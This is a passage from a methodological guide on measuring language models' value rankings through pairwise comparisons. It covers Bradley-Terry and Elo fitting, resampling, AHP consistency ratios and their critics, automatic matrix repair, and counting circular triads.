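*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) fits language models' choices with a version of Thurstone's model that gives each item its own variance. This can help when some items are more ambiguous than others. For example, if honesty's average score is 1 above care's and both have a standard deviation of 1, honesty is chosen over care 76 percent of the time. If care's standard deviation is 3, perhaps because the respondent's idea of care changes from case to case, that falls to 62 percent. But estimating a variance for each item takes more data, and Bradley-Terry is usually enough for a short list of values.

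### Elo points and the order of the games

Many leaderboards report strengths in Elo points, a scale from chess. The conversion, which the Center for AI Safety also uses for its dashboard, is

Elo = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ

A strength difference of 1 is therefore about 174 points, and a difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Only the differences between scores have meaning. If honesty scores 1650 and care scores 1500, honesty should win about 70 percent of their comparisons, but this does not make it 10 percent more important than care.

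Elo is also the name of a procedure for updating ratings after each game. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the rule as

R′ = R + K(S − E)

where R is the old rating, S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the expected result given the two ratings, and K sets the size of the change. Suppose honesty and care both start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins once. If honesty wins first, it rises to 1516 and care falls to 1484. Care's win then earns it slightly more than 16 points, because it was the underdog, and care finishes about 3 points ahead. If care wins first, honesty finishes ahead. A maximum-likelihood fit gives them equal strengths in both cases, because it uses all the answers at once and their order does not enter the formula.

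Elo and Bradley-Terry use the same formula for the probability of a win. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that each Elo update is a small step towards a better fit to the latest result, and K is the size of the step. Elo gives recent games more influence, which makes sense for a chess player whose skill changes, and *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) notes that it was designed to be easy to update as results arrive. But a language model does not change between questions unless its developer updates it, and the order of the questions is usually arbitrary. Boubdir and colleagues reshuffled the same 1,000 simulated results and found that the ratings were stable when one side won at least 60 percent of the time, but unstable when the sides were nearly equal. Averaging over at least 100 random orders largely solved the problem. When all the answers are saved, fitting Bradley-Terry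 directly is simpler.

### Every method returns a ranking

None of these methods can show when the judgments contain no consistent ranking. Suppose the respondent in the running example had called privacy twice as important as honesty, which would make the three judgments circular. The geometric mean would still give honesty 0.38, care 0.33 and privacy 0.29. This looks like a mild preference for honesty, even though the respondent put privacy above it.

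Random answers also produce rankings. If a respondent flipped a coin for each of the 21 pairs of seven values, some values would win more comparisons than others in all but about 1 in 800 attempts.

A model can produce the same ranking on every run even if its comparisons within each run form loops. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends checking both for loops within a run and for agreement between the rankings from different runs.

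Some studies remove or repair inconsistent comparisons before calculating weights. In Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, groups of law students weighed the criteria for legal decisions, and the researchers dropped 12 of the 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, use language models to weigh criteria for judging answers. If a matrix is too inconsistent, their program changes the entries that disagree most with the others, and if that fails, it requests new comparisons. Such repairs may be reasonable when the aim is to judge answers accurately, and their method was often more accurate than direct scoring. In a study of the model's own priorities, however,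 the repaired weights would partly reflect the program's changes. Such a study should also report weights from the original comparisons and how many comparisons were dropped or changed.

### Uncertainty and resampling

The usual way to estimate uncertainty is the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and refits the model. After many rounds, the middle 95 percent of the estimates for each strength gives its interval. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on scientific questions, uses 100 rounds, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends 1,000. The larger number is better for a 95 percent interval, because with 100 rounds only two or three estimates lie beyond each end.

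The standard error of a win rate depends on whether the researcher resamples answers or scenarios. Suppose six scenarios set honesty against care, and a model answers each 50 times. It always chooses honesty in four of them and always chooses care in the other two, so honesty wins 67 percent of the time. Resampling the 300 answers one by one gives a standard error of about 3 points. Resampling the six scenarios, with all 50 answers to each kept together, gives about 19 points. A claim about the model's values needs the larger figure, because it describes how the model might answer new scenarios, while the smaller one only describes how it would answer the same six again. Even the larger figure is rough with only six scenarios.

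Resampling should keep answers that share material together. Wasson and colleagues used one sentence for each of the seven principles in a block, so each sentence appeared in six pairs, and an unusually shocking sentence would affect all six. A researcher with this design should therefore resample whole blocks, keeping both option orders together. It is also useful to report how often honesty ranked above care across the resampling rounds, because separate intervals for the two strengths do not show how they vary together.

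A pooled ranking can hide a lot of variation between scenarios. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over six blocks and two option orders, four of the five models had a clear ranking of the principles. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the 12 sets of choices that were averaged. The average may describe a tendency across scenarios, but it would be wrong to present it as the order the model applies in each case. Publishing each block's ranking alongside the pooled one prevents this mistake.

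### Testing the fit on pairs left out

Narrow intervals show that the estimates are stable, but the model may still be wrong. A better test of the model is to leave out some pairs, fit it to the rest, and predict the missing answers. Suppose honesty beats care 73 percent of the time and care beats privacy 73 percent of the time. The strengths in each pair are then 1 apart, so Bradley-Terry predicts that honesty will beat privacy 88 percent of the time. If the actual figure is 60 percent, a single set of strengths does not describe the choices well. Fitting the model to all three pairs, with equal numbers of answers for each, still ranks honesty first, care second and privacy third, but it predicts 61, 61 and 72 percent, which is wrong for every pair.

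In this example, the model correctly predicts that honesty will win more often than not, but its predicted win rate is off by 28 percentage points. The share of winners predicted correctly doesn't reflect this error, so evaluating the model also requires a measure that does, such as the squared difference between predicted and observed probabilities.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young compared 50 items at a time on four tasks. They split the pairs into five groups and held out all the answers for each group in turn. They used these answers to test an ordinary Bradley-Terry model against a mixture of up to five rankings, in which each answer follows one ranking chosen at random. The mixture predicted the held-out answers at least as well in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and isotope half-lives.

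The improvement on half-lives matters for interpreting the moral results. Half-lives are facts, so a model that seems to use several rankings of them is probably confused about particular isotopes. Similarly, in comparisons of US city populations, Denver came third in two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B and forty-first in the main one. A mixture that fits moral choices well may therefore reflect several sets of values or persistent mistakes. A study of seven values also has only 21 pairs, or about four in each group, so its test of fit will be much less precise than one with 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs.

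### What "three times as important" means

Unlike a ranking, weights can show that honesty outweighs care and privacy combined, as in the running example (0.64 against 0.36). But the weights depend much more than the ranking does on taking the respondent's numbers literally. If the judgments were squared, to 9, 9 and 25, the geometric mean would give the same order but weights of 0.84, 0.14 and 0.02.

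Bradley-Terry strengths measure how reliably a respondent favours one value over another. This may have little to do with how much more the respondent would give up for that value, so the strengths are not weights in this sense. If a respondent chooses honesty over care three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, but this does not make honesty three times as important. A respondent who considers honesty only slightly more important might choose it every time.

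One stone is three times as heavy as another if it balances three copies of the other, but there is no obvious equivalent test for whether honesty matters three times as much as care. Salo and Hämäläinen (1996), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argue that a ratio should compare the value of specific differences between the options. In the father's case, a researcher could ask how much more it matters to give him a true answer instead of a false one than to leave him relieved instead of frightened. "Three times as much" then means that the change from false to true is worth three times the change from fear to relief. If the father were only mildly worried, the change to relief would be smaller, and the ratio should be higher. Salo and Hämäläinen say it is unclear whether people understand the usual questions this way, and recommend wording the questions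 so that people do.

A ratio can also have a clear meaning when the things compared come in quantities. Mazeika and colleagues use models' choices between different numbers of units to estimate how much of one good is worth a given amount of another. They assume that the value of *N* units follows a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b*. The exchange rate is then constant only if both goods have the same *a*. Otherwise it varies with the quantities, so the researcher has to state those too. To apply this method to honesty and care, a researcher would need to choose units, such as the number of people deceived and the number left frightened.

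The 1 to 9 scale also limits which ratios a respondent can express. Someone who considers honesty four times as important as care, and care four times as important as privacy, should answer 16 for honesty over privacy, but the scale stops at 9, which makes the respondent look inconsistent. Using words such as "moderately more important" doesn't avoid the problem, because the researcher must convert them into numbers, and Salo and Hämäläinen doubt that the same conversion suits every respondent and context. They suggest recalculating the results with different scales. If the ranking holds but the weights change substantially, the researcher should report only the ranking.

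## Checking graded judgments with consistency indices

Every comparison matrix produces weights, so a researcher has to check how well the weights fit the judgments. Decision analysts do this with a consistency index, which is 0 when all the judgments agree and rises as they diverge. Saaty's index is the best known, and studies that apply the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) to language models usually report it.

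### From the largest eigenvalue to the consistency ratio

In the running example, the respondent's judgments were 3 (honesty over care), 3 (care over privacy) and 5 (honesty over privacy), while the weights imply 2.47, 2.47 and 6.08. The largest eigenvalue, λ<sub>max</sub>, combines these errors. To calculate it from honesty's row, we multiply each entry by the weight of the value in that column, then divide the sum by honesty's weight. Honesty's comparison with itself contributes 1, with care 3/2.47, or 1.22, and with privacy 5/6.08, or 0.82. These add up to 3.04, and the other two rows give the same result.

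Consistent judgments would each contribute exactly 1, and errors always push the total above 3. A judgment that is too large in one row is too small by the same factor in its mirror image, and a positive number and its inverse add up to at least 2. Saaty's consistency index (CI) is the excess over *n*, divided by *n* − 1:

CI = (λ<sub>max</sub> − *n*) / (*n* − 1)

The eigenvalues of a comparison matrix add up to *n*, so the excess is minus the sum of the other *n* − 1 eigenvalues, and the CI is minus their average. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. Let ε be a stated judgment divided by the ratio that the weights imply. The CI is half the average of ε + 1/ε − 2 over all pairs. This expression is 0 for a judgment that equals the implied ratio and 0.5 for one that is double or half of it.

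Random judgments have a higher CI when there are more items, so Saaty divided the CI by a random index (RI) for matrices of the same size. The result is the consistency ratio (CR):

CR = CI / RI

Saaty calculated the random index by filling many matrices with random entries from the scale 1/9, 1/8, ..., 8, 9 and averaging their CIs, as *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (2019) explains. The usual table gives 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four, 1.12 for five and 1.32 for seven. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) gives slightly different values, such as 1.341 for seven, and notes that the index depends on the largest number on the scale. A researcher who allows grades only up to 5 therefore needs a new table.

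Saaty accepted a matrix if its CR was at most 0.1, meaning its CI was no more than a tenth of the average for random matrices. According to *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026), he first applied the 0.1 limit to the CI, without a theoretical basis, and later moved it to the CR. The change made the rule stricter for three items, where the CI limit fell to 0.058, and looser for seven, where it rose to 0.132.

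### What passes and what fails

For three items, a single number determines the CR. Let

t = a<sub>12</sub> × a<sub>23</sub> / a<sub>13</sub>

which is the ratio implied by the first two judgments divided by the ratio the respondent stated. The best compromise spreads the error equally over the three judgments, so each is off by a factor of the cube root of t. Adding up a row as before gives

λ<sub>max</sub> = 1 + t<sup>1/3</sup> + t<sup>−1/3</sup>

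Judgments of 3, 3 and 5 give t = 9/5 = 1.8. The cube root of t is 1.216 and its inverse is 0.822, so λ<sub>max</sub> is 3.039. The CI is then 0.019 and the CR is 0.03, so the matrix passes the consistency check.

Now suppose the respondent answers 3 to all three questions. Honesty still ranks above care, care above privacy and honesty above privacy, so the order is transitive. But t is 3, which makes λ<sub>max</sub> 3.136 and the CR 0.12, so the matrix fails. It fails only because the respondent calls honesty 3 times as important as privacy when the other two answers imply 9. If the first two answers are 3, any third answer from 4 to 9 passes.

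In the last case, honesty is 1.1 times as important as care, care is 1.1 times as important as privacy, and privacy is 1.1 times as important as honesty. These judgments (1.1, 1.1 and 1/1.1) form a loop that no ranking can fit. Yet t is only 1.331, λ<sub>max</sub> is 3.009 and the CR is 0.008, so the matrix passes easily. The weights are equal, which fits the judgments closely because all the ratios are near 1.

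Saaty's scale has no 1.1, although averaging several answers can produce one. With whole-number grades, the mildest loop among three items is 2, 2 and 1/2, which has a CR of 0.43 and fails. In a longer list, a loop can pass. Suppose a respondent comparing seven values gives a loop of 3s among honesty, care and privacy, while the other 18 judgments are exactly what one would expect if those three were tied. The CR is 0.08, so the matrix passes even though the respondent contradicts a clear preference. If a second respondent puts all seven values in a strict order but grades every comparison 3, the matrix fails with a CR of 0.11.

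Researchers create the second pattern themselves if they convert plain choices into a matrix by entering the same ratio for every win. Yang and colleagues do this and point out that it makes even transitive choices look inconsistent. The size of the effect depends on the ratio. For the same strict order of seven values, entering 3 gives a CR of 0.11, while entering 2 gives 0.04.

The CR therefore measures how closely one set of weights can reproduce the stated ratios. It does not show whether the preferences contain a loop. *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (Pant, Kumar and Mazurek, 2024) calls a loop "ordinal" inconsistency and a mismatch of ratios "cardinal" inconsistency. A researcher who needs to know whether any ranking fits all the judgments should look for circular triads, using only the direction of each judgment.

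### The worst triad and the average error

Koczkodaj's index is the inconsistency score of the worst set of three judgments in the matrix. If t is the ratio of one judgment to the value implied by the other two, the triad's score is 1 − 1/t when t is above 1 and 1 − t otherwise. Koczkodaj proposed a limit of 1/3, which allows a judgment to differ from its implied value by a factor of up to 1.5. Saaty's limit allows a factor of about 2.8 for three items.

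The geometric consistency index goes with the geometric mean method. It takes the logarithm of each ε, using the geometric mean weights, and adds up the squares:

GCI = 2 / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) × Σ (ln ε<sub>ij</sub>)²

where the sum covers each pair once. For three items this is (ln t)²/3, and a CR of 0.1 corresponds to a GCI of about 0.34. The table gives all three indices for the cases above.

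| Judgments | Does a ranking fit? | CR | Koczkodaj | GCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 5 | Yes | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 3, 3, 3 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 1.1, 1.1, 1/1.1 | No | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Seven values, one loop of 3s | No | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Seven values in strict order, all graded 3 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

With three items, all three indices always rank matrices in the same order, because each depends only on how far t is from 1. Their acceptance tests can still give different results. The running example, for instance, passes Saaty's test but fails Koczkodaj's. With more items, the rankings can also differ. The loop among seven values scores much worse than the strict order on Koczkodaj's index but better on the other two. None of the indices reliably detects loops, since the faint loop has the lowest score in the table on all three.

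Mazurek (2017), in *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons*, explains the disagreement by dividing indices into those based on an average and those based on an extreme. An index based on an average uses every judgment but can hide one bad error, while one based on an extreme detects that error but ignores the rest of the matrix. Mazurek suggests that a decision maker could combine the two and choose how much weight each gets.

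### Axioms, and why they do not settle the choice

Decision analysts invented most indices independently, without agreeing on what an index should do. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2013), in *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, proposed five requirements:

1. All perfectly consistent matrices, and no others, receive one particular value, usually 0.
2. Listing the items in a different order does not change the index.
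3. Making every judgment more extreme, by raising them all to the same power above 1, does not lower the index.
4. Starting from a consistent matrix, moving one judgment further from its original value does not lower the index.
5. The index is continuous, so a tiny change in a judgment cannot make it jump.

The third requirement is that an inconsistency index should not fall when contradictory preferences become more intense. For example, if a respondent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by a factor of 2, the index should be at least as high after cubing every judgment, which raises each factor to 8. Brunelli and Fedrizzi show that an index based on the column totals of the matrix violates this requirement. In one four-item example, the index first rises as the judgments become more extreme, then falls back towards the value for perfect consistency.

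Of the seven indices they examined, four failed at least one requirement. Saaty's CI and the GCI met all five, and Mazurek later proved that Koczkodaj's index does too. The requirements therefore rule out some poor indices but do not determine whether an index should measure average or worst-case inconsistency. Mazurek adds a sixth requirement, that the index should have an upper limit, because a value such as 984,669 is hard to interpret. Koczkodaj's index never exceeds 1, while the CI and the GCI have no upper limit when the size of the judgments is unlimited.

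Barzilai's relative error, one of the rejected indices, is the share of the variation in the judgments' logarithms that the weights do not explain. For answers of 3, 3 and 3 it is 0.11. For the faint loop of 1.1s it is 1, the highest possible value, because equal weights explain none of the preferences, however weak they are. The CR for the same loop is close to 0 because the errors are small. Brunelli and Fedrizzi reject the relative error partly because it is not continuous. It is 0 when all judgments equal 1, but it can jump to 1 after an arbitrarily small change. That is a fair objection to using it as a measure of distance, but it may be more useful than the CR for checking whether weak preferences have any common order.

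Such conflicts also occur outside special cases. Brunelli compared the relative error with another index on 2,000 six-item matrices and found examples that were almost consistent by one index and extremely inconsistent by the other.

Researchers disagree most sharply about how far good judgments should make up for a bad one. Suppose a respondent considers all the values equal but gives one comparison a 9. The CR is 0.48 with three values, 0.15 with five and 0.08 with seven, so the same error passes if the list is long enough. Koczkodaj's index is 0.89 in all three cases. Koczkodaj and Szwarc considered it absurd that the CI of such a matrix approaches 0 as the list grows, and they rejected every index with this property.

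Brunelli defends averaging because when many judgments agree and one does not, the odd one is probably a slip, and it affects the weights less as the list grows. Koczkodaj's index can also give questionable results. In Brunelli's example, it rates a five-item matrix in which 3 of the 10 triads are inconsistent as worse than one in which all 10 are inconsistent, but each slightly less than those 3.

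Both arguments are sound, but they suit different tasks. If a researcher wants weights for a whole list, one outlier among 21 judgments may not matter much. Koczkodaj's index is more useful for finding a judgment to recheck, although it identifies three judgments and does not show which one is wrong. Changing one of the three also affects other triads. In another of Brunelli's examples, raising a judgment from 7 to 7.5 makes one triad less consistent and two more consistent.

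### Is 0.1 the right limit?

Critics of the 0.1 rule mainly object that the number is arbitrary, and studies apply different limits. *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (Bose, 2025) describes a stricter version with a limit of 0.05 for three or four items, while He and colleagues use 0.15 for matrices that language models produce. Three answers of 3 would pass the 0.15 limit but fail Saaty's limit of 0.1.

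Having some limit is easier to justify than having this particular one. Perfect consistency is an unrealistic requirement on a scale of whole numbers and their inverses. Obata and Shiraishi report that only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible four-item matrices are perfectly consistent, or about one in 70,000. Pant and colleagues add that without a limit, a decision maker has no guidance on whether to revise or accept the judgments. A conventional limit also lets readers compare studies, provided that the studies report the actual CR and don't just call it "acceptable".

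The 0.1 threshold may not mean the same thing for lists of different lengths. For three items, 22 percent of all possible matrices on Saaty's scale pass, so a respondent could pass that often by picking grades at random. *Improving AHP Consistency Through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak, 2025) reviews a study by Çoban which found that almost no random matrices pass for six or more items. Passing with three values is therefore weak evidence that the respondent was not guessing, but passing with seven is strong evidence.

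To make matrices of different sizes comparable, Obata and Shiraishi argue that the index for a full matrix should equal the average index of the smaller matrices formed by leaving out one item at a time. One existing index, the average of t + 1/t − 2 over all triads, has this property. It equals 1.33 for the strict order with all 3s, whether three values are compared or seven. The index still needs a limit, which this property does not supply.

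Critics also object to random matrices as the baseline. Bose argues that people choose their grades with some purpose, so doing much better than chance is not much of an achievement. To simulate more realistic respondents, he draws random weights, calculates their exact ratios, and replaces each ratio above 1 with one of the five nearest grades, chosen at random. He then looks for reversals, where the weights for the full matrix favour one of two items but the weights for a triad favour the other. In one five-item example, two items have almost equal weights overall (0.335 and 0.337), but in one triad the first gets more than twice the weight of the second.

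Bose reports that a classifier based on these reversals is 97 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for the CR. The correct labels came from an algorithm that sorted the simulated matrices into two groups by the number and size of their reversals. The classifier used the same two features, which gave it a large advantage over the CR, so its higher accuracy does not show that it is better at recognising careless or confused respondents.

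The random baseline is easier to defend if it is used only to correct for size, because it can show how fast the CI grows with the length of the list without resembling a real respondent. A simulation of careful respondents would be a better guide to how much inconsistency is harmless, which the random baseline cannot show.

Missing answers create a more practical problem, for example when a model refuses some comparisons. Fewer judgments leave fewer chances for a contradiction, so random incomplete matrices have a lower CI. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) warns that the standard random index then lets too many matrices pass, and that the excess grows with the number of missing answers. It recommends a random index calculated for that number. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) finds that the pattern of known comparisons also changes both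 the random index and the share of random matrices that pass, and notes that this might call the 10 percent rule into question.

### How consistent are language models' matrices?

*CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test, of a tool that helps people choose products or hotels from reviews. The tool asks GPT-5.2 to list criteria, such as print quality and running costs, and to compare them on Saaty's scale. The researchers tested its consistency on 20 decisions in areas such as travel, health and finance, which produced 117 matrices. Only 67 (57 percent) had a CR of 0.1 or less. The average CR was 0.105 and the highest was 0.404.

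The pass rate may be lower for harder comparisons. The tool asks for four to six main criteria, each with two to four subcriteria, so no matrix has more than six items, and a matrix with only two items always has a CR of 0. The test also covers criteria for practical decisions, so it doesn't show how consistently GPT-5.2 would compare honesty, care and privacy. It does show that researchers cannot assume a recent model's graded judgments will be consistent.

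Other studies report better results, but from weaker tests. In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), a ChatGPT 5 agent played a panel of experts and compared ten criteria for judging cybersecurity training environments. The CR was 0.069, but this was for a single matrix, and the agent drew up a consensus after reading published guidelines. A low CR is more informative if the model answers each pair in a separate conversation, because it then can't adjust later answers to match earlier ones.

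*Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI* (2024) used GPT-4 to play seven "virtual experts" and combined their matrices with a geometric mean. The combined matrix had a CR well below 0.1, which the authors took as a sign that the experts' judgments were "reliably coherent". But combining matrices can cancel out contradictions. Suppose one expert prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with a rating of 3, and another expert gives the reverse judgments. Every combined judgment is then 1 and the CR is 0, even though both experts were badly inconsistent. Researchers should calculate the CR for each respondent, or each run of a model, before combining the matrices.

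A low CR can also come from how the researcher builds the matrix. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) uses a program to calculate the comparisons from statistical distances between datasets, which the paper says "enforces consistency by design". The CR of such a matrix is a check on the program, not on whether a model can make consistent judgments.

Human respondents can also fail the test. Han and colleagues discarded law students' annotations, partly because they were inconsistent, even though an expert had trained the students at length.

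### What automatic repair changes

Wu and colleagues ran an automatic repair on their 117 matrices, and all of them then passed. The average CR fell from 0.105 to 0.007, and the highest CR after the repair was 0.037. The method starts from a target set of weights and calculates the ratios they imply. It then searches for a matrix close to those ratios that uses only grades on Saaty's scale and has a CR of 0.1 or less. It changes the judgments in order of their effect on the CR, starting with the largest.

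A matrix built from a single set of weights is consistent apart from rounding, so a low CR is almost guaranteed. For the respondent who answered 3 to all three questions, the weights imply ratios of about 2.1, 2.1 and 4.3, which round to 2, 2 and 4. Using these rounded ratios lowers the CR from 0.12 to 0, while the weights barely change, from 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14 to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The repair replaces the respondent's judgments with three answers the respondent never gave, derived from weights the researcher already had.

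Repairing a loop does more damage. If honesty beats care, care beats privacy and privacy beats honesty, each by a factor of 3, the weights are equal and the method would replace every judgment with 1. The repaired matrix describes someone who has no preference at all. Another program might try to keep as many of the original answers as possible and change only one. That also works, but there are three ways to do it:

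| Judgment changed | New answer | Resulting order | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy against honesty | Honesty is 9 times as important | Honesty, care, privacy | 0 |
| Honesty against care | Care is 9 times as important | Care, privacy, honesty | 0 |
| Care against privacy | Privacy is 9 times as important | Privacy, honesty, care | 0 |

Each repair puts a different value first, but all of them produce perfectly consistent matrices, so the CR cannot be used to choose between them. A program would have to use another rule, such as the smallest total change, and here that rule gives a three-way tie. The choice requires evidence about what the respondent meant, which the matrix does not contain.

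Asking the respondent again is better, because the new answers are at least the respondent's own. Yang and colleagues do this with criteria for scoring chatbot responses. If the CR is too high, their program shows the model its previous judgments and reasons, asks about every pair again in both orders, and keeps the new matrix only if its CR is lower. Because the program discards worse attempts, even a model that answered at random would tend to lower its CR over several rounds, so a lower CR isn't evidence that the model has thought more carefully. Stronger evidence comes from six benchmarks, where the final weights agreed with the preferred responses more often than equal weights did. That supports using the whole method to score responses, but it doesn't show that the revised answers are closer to the model's own priorities.

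People can also make the corrections by hand. In one of Wu and colleagues' case studies, a management professor was choosing a hotel for a business trip, and the tool showed that the judgments about cancellation flexibility were the least consistent with the others. The professor lowered one of them in three steps, and the CR fell from 0.183 to 0.080. Working by hand lets someone who knows the purpose of the decision reject a change that makes no sense. But the display showed the inconsistency shrinking after each step, which may encourage people to accept whichever answer improves the score.

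Maceika and colleagues found similar problems in a review of 24 recent articles on AHP consistency. Many methods adjust judgments automatically without explaining the changes to the person who made the judgments. One method keeps adjusting them until the CR is below 0.0001. They warn that the result can be mathematically consistent and still not reflect what the person intended. They also cite simulations by Sato and Tan, which found no significant correlation between the CR and how well the weights matched human perception.

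A researcher can check whether a repair is right only against answers that the repair program has not used. With the loop of 3s, the three single-answer repairs disagree about which value comes first, so answers to new scenarios for the same pairs could support one of them. If the model again puts honesty above care, care above privacy and privacy above honesty, the loop is probably not a slip, and the original matrix describes the model better than any repaired matrix.

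## Detecting cycles in either-or choices

An either-or choice doesn't record how strong the preference is, so a researcher can't calculate a consistency ratio from it without making up a number. The researcher can still test whether a set of choices fits a ranking by counting circular triads, which are sets of three values whose choices form a loop. If the respondent has answered every pair, checking sets of three is enough, because some three of the values in any longer loop also form a loop. Suppose honesty beats care, care beats privacy, privacy beats fairness and fairness beats honesty. Either choice between honesty and privacy then completes a loop of three, with fairness if honesty wins and with care if privacy wins.

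### Counting circular triads

Suppose a respondent compares five values in all ten pairs. Honesty and care win three times each, privacy wins twice, and fairness and loyalty win once each. These totals are enough to count the loops. In a triple without a loop, one value beats the other two. In a loop, each value wins once. A value with *s* wins beats both others in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of values it has beaten. That makes three triples each for honesty and care, one for privacy and none for the other two. Five values form ten triples, and seven have a clear winner, so three are circular. In general,

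T = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*<sub>i</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub> − 1)/2

Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence, zeta (ζ), compares this count with the largest possible one:

ζ = 1 − T/T<sub>max</sub>

where T<sub>max</sub> is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 for an odd number of values and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 for an even number. Five values can have at most five circular triads, so ζ is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4.

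A single answer could produce this result, even though it looks like the work of a badly confused respondent. Suppose nine of the ten choices follow the order honesty, care, privacy, fairness, loyalty, and in the tenth the respondent puts loyalty above honesty. The win totals are then 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Honesty beats care, privacy and fairness, each of those beats loyalty, and loyalty beats honesty, which makes three loops. If the respondent had instead reversed honesty and care, there would be no loops, only a different ranking. Reversing one answer in a perfect ranking creates one loop for every value that lies between the two. It is therefore worth listing the circular triads and checking whether they share a pair before concluding anything from a low ζ.

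### How well coin flips do

The three choices within a triad can turn out in eight ways, two of which are circular. A respondent who chooses by coin flip will therefore make a quarter of all triads circular, on average. For five values, that is 2.5 circular triads and a ζ of 0.5, so the respondent with a ζ of 0.4 was slightly less consistent than the average for random choices. About 53 percent of respondents choosing at random would produce three or more circular triads.

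| Values | Pairs | Most circular triads possible | Average ζ from coin flips | Chance that coin flips give a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 8 | 0.38 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 14 | 0.38 | 0.24% |

With five values, answers with no cycles are only weak evidence that the respondent has a ranking, because coin flips produce them about one time in eight. A list needs at least six values for a perfect score to meet the usual 5 percent standard. With seven, a respondent can have up to three circular triads (a ζ of 0.79) and still meet it, since only 3.3 percent of coin-flippers would have so few. No single cutoff for ζ suits every list, because the average ζ from random choices falls as the list grows. Any report of ζ should therefore include the number of circular triads expected from random choices.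 The software used in *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people like labels on maps, also gives this number.

A respondent who does have a ranking can also fail the test. If someone has a firm order of seven values but answers wrongly one time in ten on every pair, about 9 percent of triads, or about three, will be circular. This gives a ζ of 0.78, which is right at the limit for distinguishing the person's answers from random choices.

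These formulas assume that every pair has a winner. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the count to ties, which create new kinds of inconsistent triad. Among four values, all four triads can be inconsistent when ties are allowed, compared with at most two when they are not. A researcher who offers a neutral option therefore needs a different maximum.

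### When some pairs have no answer

A tight budget or a model's refusals can leave gaps. Pokharel and colleagues estimate ζ from the triples in which all three pairs have an answer. If *r* is the share of those triples that are circular, then

ζ ≈ 1 − *r* × *f*

where *f* is the total number of triples divided by T<sub>max</sub>. This works out as 4(*n* − 2)/(*n* + 1) for an odd number of values and 4(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 2) for an even number. The paper's printed formula for *r* divides by the number of pairs, which is a slip. Its text describes a share of triples, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) defines its own cycle rate that way.

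For seven values, *f* is 2.5. If a researcher asks 15 of the 21 pairs, chosen at random, about 12 of the 35 triples will be complete. Two circular triads among the 12 give an estimate of 0.58. A third would lower it to 0.38, the average when answers are chosen by coin flip. The method suits long lists much better because they have many more complete triples. With 500 items and 40 percent of the pairs, there are more than a million.

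The estimate is right on average only if the missing comparisons are unrelated to the answers. Random sampling guarantees this, but a model that refuses the hardest conflicts removes the pairs most likely to form loops, which makes the estimate of ζ too high. If a researcher only compares honesty with each of six other values, no triple is complete. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests cannot detect any inconsistency in designs like this, where the comparisons link the items without forming a closed circuit.

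### When each choice is a probability

A model that chooses honesty over care 60 percent of the time will give inconsistent answers if a researcher asks often enough. Researchers therefore need to define transitivity in terms of probabilities, and decision theorists have several ways to do this. Wasson and colleagues use three of them to test moral choices for transitivity.

Weak stochastic transitivity depends only on which value in each pair wins more often. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least half the time. Choice probabilities that meet this condition fit a single ranking, though the preferences may be weak. The strict version, which Wasson and colleagues call the high certainty model, requires the respondent to choose the higher-ranked value in every pair at least 90 percent of the time.

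The random-utility test allows for more than one ranking. It supposes that the respondent draws a ranking at random for each question and answers from it, and it asks whether any mixture of rankings could produce the observed probabilities. Every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, which leads to a limit for each triple:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

With up to five values, checking this limit for every triple in every order is enough. Seven values require a fuller test, in which a computer searches for weights on the 5,040 possible rankings that together reproduce the 21 probabilities.

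In the table, A is honesty, B is care and C is privacy.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strict (0.9) | Mixture of rankings |
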